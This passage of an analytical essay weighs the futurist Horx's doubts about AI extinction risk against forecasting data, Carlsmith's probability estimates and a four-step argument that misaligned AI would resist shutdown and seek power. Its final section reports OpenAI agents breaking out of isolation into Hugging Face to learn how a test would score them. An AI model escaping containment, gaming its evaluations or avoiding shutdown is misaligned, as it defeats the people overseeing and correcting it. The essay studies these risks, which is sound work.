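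Ćirković argues against the fear of AI from biology, pointing out that new forms of life often leave older ones in place. Bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells, and birds flourished alongside mammals. These examples show that a more advanced form need not wipe out its predecessors, but it still could, and people have exterminated many species, including the passenger pigeon. Ćirković also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that future AIs will be our descendants and that fighting them would be an evolutionary mistake. That affects how bad it would be if machines replaced us, but not how likely it is.

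### Why people hold a belief and whether it is true

The history of spaceflight shows that a religious motive can tell us little about whether a prediction is right. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to raise all its dead ancestors. He thought the Earth would be too small for them, so people would have to settle other planets. Russian cosmism began with his ideas, and it is one of the sources of the cosmism that the C in TESCREAL stands for.

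Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher who had read in Fedorov's library as a young man, also expected people to travel into space, and in 1903 he published a technical reason for thinking it possible. A rocket's gain in speed equals *v* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *v* is the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ is its mass at launch and *m*₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone. Reaching orbit takes about 7.8 kilometres per second. With exhaust at 4.4 kilometres per second, and before allowing for gravity and air resistance, a rocket must start out about six times as heavy as it ends up, which is hard but not impossible to achieve.

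Anyone could check this calculation without knowing what Fedorov hoped for, or how far Tsiolkovsky shared the hope. Fedorov's faith led him to predict both space travel, which people achieved in 1961, and the resurrection of the dead, which has not happened. A critic who rejected both predictions because of their religious origin would have been wrong about space travel.

The same holds for superintelligence. A member of the Church of Perpetual Life may expect it because a clever enough machine could abolish death, while an engineer may expect it because each new system does better on tests than the last. If they predict the same date, they will both be right or both be wrong. But if progress stalls for ten years, the engineer has a reason to lower the estimate, whereas the believer may simply move the date. Horx's runaway narrative describes the believer's reaction well, and readers can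 look for that reaction in a forecaster's record.

Motives also matter because they affect which evidence people collect and publish. Suppose a true claim passes a type of test 80 per cent of the time and a false claim passes 10 per cent of the time. If researchers announce a single test in advance and the claim passes, a reader should multiply the odds that it is true by eight. Now suppose enthusiasts run ten independent tests and report only that the claim passed one. A true claim would almost certainly pass at least once, but a false one would also do so about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^10). The reader should then multiply the odds by only about 1.5, although the published result looks the same.

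The religious comparison is most useful as a reason to check claims that people badly want to be true. A reader should ask for all ten results, for dated predictions and for a judgement from somebody who doesn't share the hope. A claim that passes these checks deserves belief, whatever its supporters want. If nobody has run the checks, the reader should be less sure of the claim, but their absence doesn't prove it false.

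The suspicion of wishful thinking applies most directly to promises such as immortality, which many people would love to believe. It explains warnings that machines will kill everyone less well, because few people want to believe them. Torres suggests that self-importance is another motive, and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky believe the fate of the world depends on a few exceptional minds, including their own. That would be a good reason to check their warnings strictly. Reassurances from companies that profit from AI need equally strict checking, because those companies have a motive to play the warnings down.

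## What forecasts and AI systems show about his doubts

Some of the people who warn about AI have no obvious link with transhumanism. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for research on the neural networks behind today's AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues argue that companies are building agents, AI systems that plan and act on their own, and that people could permanently lose control of them. They would rather build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, which has little in common with the transhumanist hope of merging with machines.

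Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the prize, gives similar warnings. In Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* ("Are We at the Mercy of the Machines", 2025), the Viennese professor Sarah Spiekermann objects that people attribute extraordinary competence to computer scientists who work closely with language models. Her objection is fair, because Yann LeCun, the third winner, knows as much about neural networks as the other two and dismisses the danger. Readers therefore have to examine the argument itself.

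### The argument in four premises

1. Companies will build AI systems that are better than people at the things that bring power, such as planning, research, persuasion and breaking into computers.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from ours, because training rewards behaviour that looks right and nobody can reliably check which goal a system has learned.
3. Such a system will have an incentive to keep resources and avoid shutdown, since both help with almost any goal.
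4. People will fail to correct the system in time.

If all four premises hold, humanity could permanently lose control of its future, and might die out.

Horx mainly disputes that machines will become so capable. He told Hollogschwandtner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist ein Irrtum* ("Artificial Intelligence Is an Error"), that nobody designed AI to be creative, so it can't find creative solutions for the future. He also has some reason to doubt that people will fail to correct the machines, because he expects people to resist when companies push AI into everything. He has no known view on whether AI systems will learn the wrong goals. His remark that machines lack feelings doesn't remove their incentive to avoid shutdown. His account of why frightening stories spread doesn't address any of the four premises.

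The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities to the steps of a similar argument for the period up to 2070. Rose Hadshar lists them in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that advanced planning systems become possible and affordable, and 80 per cent that companies have strong incentives to build and use them. He gave 40 per cent that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, and 65 per cent that some systems then seek power in ways that do enormous damage. Each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all four is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65, or about 14 per cent. Carlsmith also allowed for the chance that people would regain control, which lowered his estimate of a final catastrophe to about 5 per cent.

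These numbers are guesses, but they show how far Horx's doubts could lower the estimated risk. If he persuaded a reader to cut the chance of advanced systems from 65 per cent to 20, the final figure would fall to about 1.5 per cent. Doubt about capability has to be very strong to make the risk negligible.

### Forecasts that turned out wrong

In the German version of his Monocle essay, Horx repeats that nobody can ever refute a long-term technology forecast, but some that gave dates have failed. In 1964 Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published a survey of what leading scientists and engineers expected. Three of their forecasts, which Popp (2022) reports in *Techno-Futurismus oder technologischer Humanismus* ("Techno-Futurism or Technological Humanism"), did not come true on time: a temporary research base on the Moon by 1975, control of the weather by 1980 and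 many motorways for self-driving cars by 2000.

Horx's own company knew that long-term forecasts could be checked. The Zukunftsinstitut's *Erfolgreiche Prognosen von Gestern* ("Yesterday's Successful Forecasts," 2010) describes a branch of the field that studies who made right and wrong forecasts, and why. This research would be impossible if such forecasts could not be refuted.

Ray Kurzweil, Horx's main example, also gives dates for his forecasts. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2009 people would dictate most of their text to computers, but they didn't. Kurzweil later graded his own 147 predictions for 2009 and counted 127 as correct or essentially correct. That score is a good reason to have someone else grade forecasts, and other people could check these because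 they were dated.

Horx gives two better reasons for his complaint in the same essay. By the time a forecast falls due, he writes, people have lost interest or died, and the context has changed. He mentions with some amusement that the futurist Herman Kahn, who weighed 180 kilos, predicted effective slimming pills. Such drugs are now on sale, decades later than Kahn expected, and few people have gone back to credit him for the prediction or fault him for its timing.

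Popp, an academic futures researcher, explains more fully than Horx why technologies so often arrive later than forecast. Experts predict what engineers could build, but laws, pension systems, existing buildings and people's habits slow its spread. The paperless office, which forecasters promised in the late 1960s, is still rare. Popp also reports that 48 per cent of Germans in a representative survey expected robots about as intelligent as people by 2040. He called this unrealistic, partly because machines can't love, quarrel or enjoy music. The delays he describes are real, but this argument has the same weakness as Horx's remark about feelings, because a machine can do research without enjoying music.

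### The superforecasters' answer

Horx does admire Philip Tetlock's superforecasters. He writes that they are careful and self-critical, avoid linear models and understand turbulence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters about the risk of human extinction.

Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease from June to October. They answered questions alone and in teams, exchanged arguments and revised their answers over four stages. The organisers paid for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Because forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 couldn't be checked in time, they rewarded those who best predicted what the other participants would say.

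The table gives the median forecasts on AI, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The last row comes from a smaller group who answered a survey after the tournament.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Humanity dies out by 2100, if AI that can fully replace human labour arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

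The superforecasters were far less worried than the experts, which fits Horx's scepticism. But a 0.38 per cent chance of eight billion people dying still amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. The superforecasters thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

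The experts' higher figure should be treated with some caution. According to the full study, as quoted by a reader in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many in that movement already worried about AI. The wording of a question can also change the answers. When researchers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. Nobody knows how far this affected the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities.

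*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers Horx more support. After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's mind. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they won't face embarrassing feedback for a long time. This is the best evidence so far for Horx's suspicion that forecasters are bolder when nobody can check them. It applies to sceptics too, since they didn't change their minds either.

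### Scoring the forecasts

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. One was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…*.

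The Brier score measures the error in these forecasts. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. The superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. One bad score proves little, because unlikely things sometimes happen, but both groups made the same mistake on three other tests of AI. Across all four, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent.

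AI100, a panel of specialists that reviews the field every five years, was very positive in 2021 about the potential for rapid progress. But Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development says in hpd's *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* ("AI Has Become a Defining Force in Our World") that even this panel failed to foresee the ChatGPT moment.

The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI, but they overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed. The usual complaint about technological hype was right about hydrogen and carbon removal, but applying it to AI would have led to poor forecasts.

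Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that continued the current trend, which is awkward for Horx, who praises superforecasters for avoiding linear models. The institute points out that many questions concerned things that change slowly, which suits such a formula. Even so, drawing a straight line works better than Horx allows, at least over two or three years.

Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on extinction, so the data don't show that people who underestimated AI progress also underestimated the danger. But the superforecasters who took the later survey raised their median estimate of extinction from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent on the assumption that human-level AI arrives by 2070. If they now think such AI more likely than they did in 2022, then by their own answers their overall estimate should move towards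 1 per cent.

The extinction forecasts are extremely hard to score. If humanity is still alive in 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent will earn a Brier score of about 0.00001 and the experts' 3 per cent a score of 0.0009. Both are nearly perfect, so even after 78 years the scores will barely separate the two groups. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that feedback on this subject is slow and has few good substitutes. Horx is therefore close to right about extinction forecasts, although the difficulty comes from small probabilities and distant dates, not from forecasters who keep moving the date.

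### Horx's own forecasts

In 2010 Horx predicted that in five or six years nobody would be talking about Facebook. The site had about 600 million monthly users at the end of that year and more than 1.8 billion at the end of 2016. When the Augsburger Allgemeine raised this in 2024, he laughed and admitted that he had been too fast, and angry as well, but added that the forecast had come true, "only much later". This defence is an example of the runaway narrative, a term Horx himself introduced. His interviewer supported him by noting that mainly older people now use Facebook, but a site can lose its teenagers and still be one of the most used in the world.

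Horx gave no probability, so his forecast has no Brier score. If he was 90 per cent sure, he would have scored 0.81, slightly better than the experts on the mathematics contest. A single miss of that size shouldn't ruin anyone's reputation. Excusing it by counting a late result as a success is worse, because a forecaster who does that can't learn from the error.

Some of his other forecasts have held up better. In the same interview he said that moves to keep children under 15 away from smartphones would prevail. A year later Australia barred children under 16 from having accounts on major social media sites, a somewhat different measure but clearly part of the same movement. In 2017 he told TÜV Nord that computers could take over driving and the detection of standard tumours, and both forecasts look sound. According to a caption on that interview, he believes the whole topic of AI is pure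 hype. He actually said that "much of what is being said" was hype, which is a weaker claim and was probably true.

According to Müller, Horx used his *Zukunfts-Manifest* (1997) to mock the fashion for announcing the end of things, and observed that none of these endings had come about. His examples included the end of work, the end of history and *The End of the World*, a 1996 book by the philosopher John Leslie about the ways humanity might die out. Leslie put the risk at about 30 per cent over the next five centuries. Spread evenly, that is about 0.07 per cent a year, so Leslie himself would have been almost certain that humanity would survive to 1997. Horx's observation was correct, but it did not show whether Leslie was wrong.

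Müller mainly complains that Horx, once a serious intellectual, increasingly appears as an esoteric life coach. He also likens Horx to a chameleon who, when the rosy future fails to arrive, turns from a futurist back into a trend researcher and describes the present instead. In 2001, just as the internet boom collapsed, Horx published *Smart Capitalism*, which praised the new markets. His next slogan was that the New Economy was dead and the "Next Economy" had arrived. Müller also reports that Horx told an Austrian marketing magazine he could see more than a thousand years into probable futures. Müller's tone is mocking, but the timing of the book is easy to check.

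In *Answers to four frequently asked questions*, Horx calls his method "holistic prognostics" and says it draws on systems theory, game theory, probability, evolution, psychology, economics, philosophy and humour. Some of these fields are useful to a forecaster, but listing them doesn't show how often the method has been right, and Horx has published no known record of scored forecasts. The superforecasters he admires earned that name through predictions that other people recorded and scored.

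### What AI systems did in 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude had helped find a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers dating from 1859. Anthropic estimated that Claude was also leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. By then, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The evaluator METR reported in August that they did so mainly to learn how a test would score them.

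The proof is strong evidence against Horx's doubts about capability, because the best mathematicians had looked for it for more than 160 years. This is true even if he reserves the word "creative" for people. His description of chatbots in 2023 as a "stochastic parrot" doesn't help predict what such systems can do now. Claude's share of Anthropic's research matters for the singularity, but it doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier.

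The break-in is a small, real case of a system with the wrong goal acquiring something useful to it. Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, but they did so to take information that would help them with a test. This happened during testing, before the slow public adoption that Horx and Popp expect to tame new technology. But people discovered what the agents had done and were able to investigate it, so the failure to contain them did not become a permanent loss of control.

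To cause extinction, an AI system would have to keep defeating people even after they knew it was hostile and had other AI systems helping them fight it. Some participants in the 2022 tournament thought it would fail for logistical reasons, since millions of people live in remote places and it would gain little by killing them. Others replied that it could use engineered diseases and might need to succeed only once. The events of 2026 don't settle this disagreement.

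Much remains uncertain in Carlsmith's estimate. If a reader now treats advanced planning systems as certain, his 5 per cent rises to just under 8. If the break-in also persuades that reader to raise from 40 to 60 per cent the chance that safe systems are much harder to build, it rises to about 12 per cent. Both calculations keep his estimate that people still have a better than even chance of regaining control after AI systems have done enormous damage, though nobody has yet had to try.
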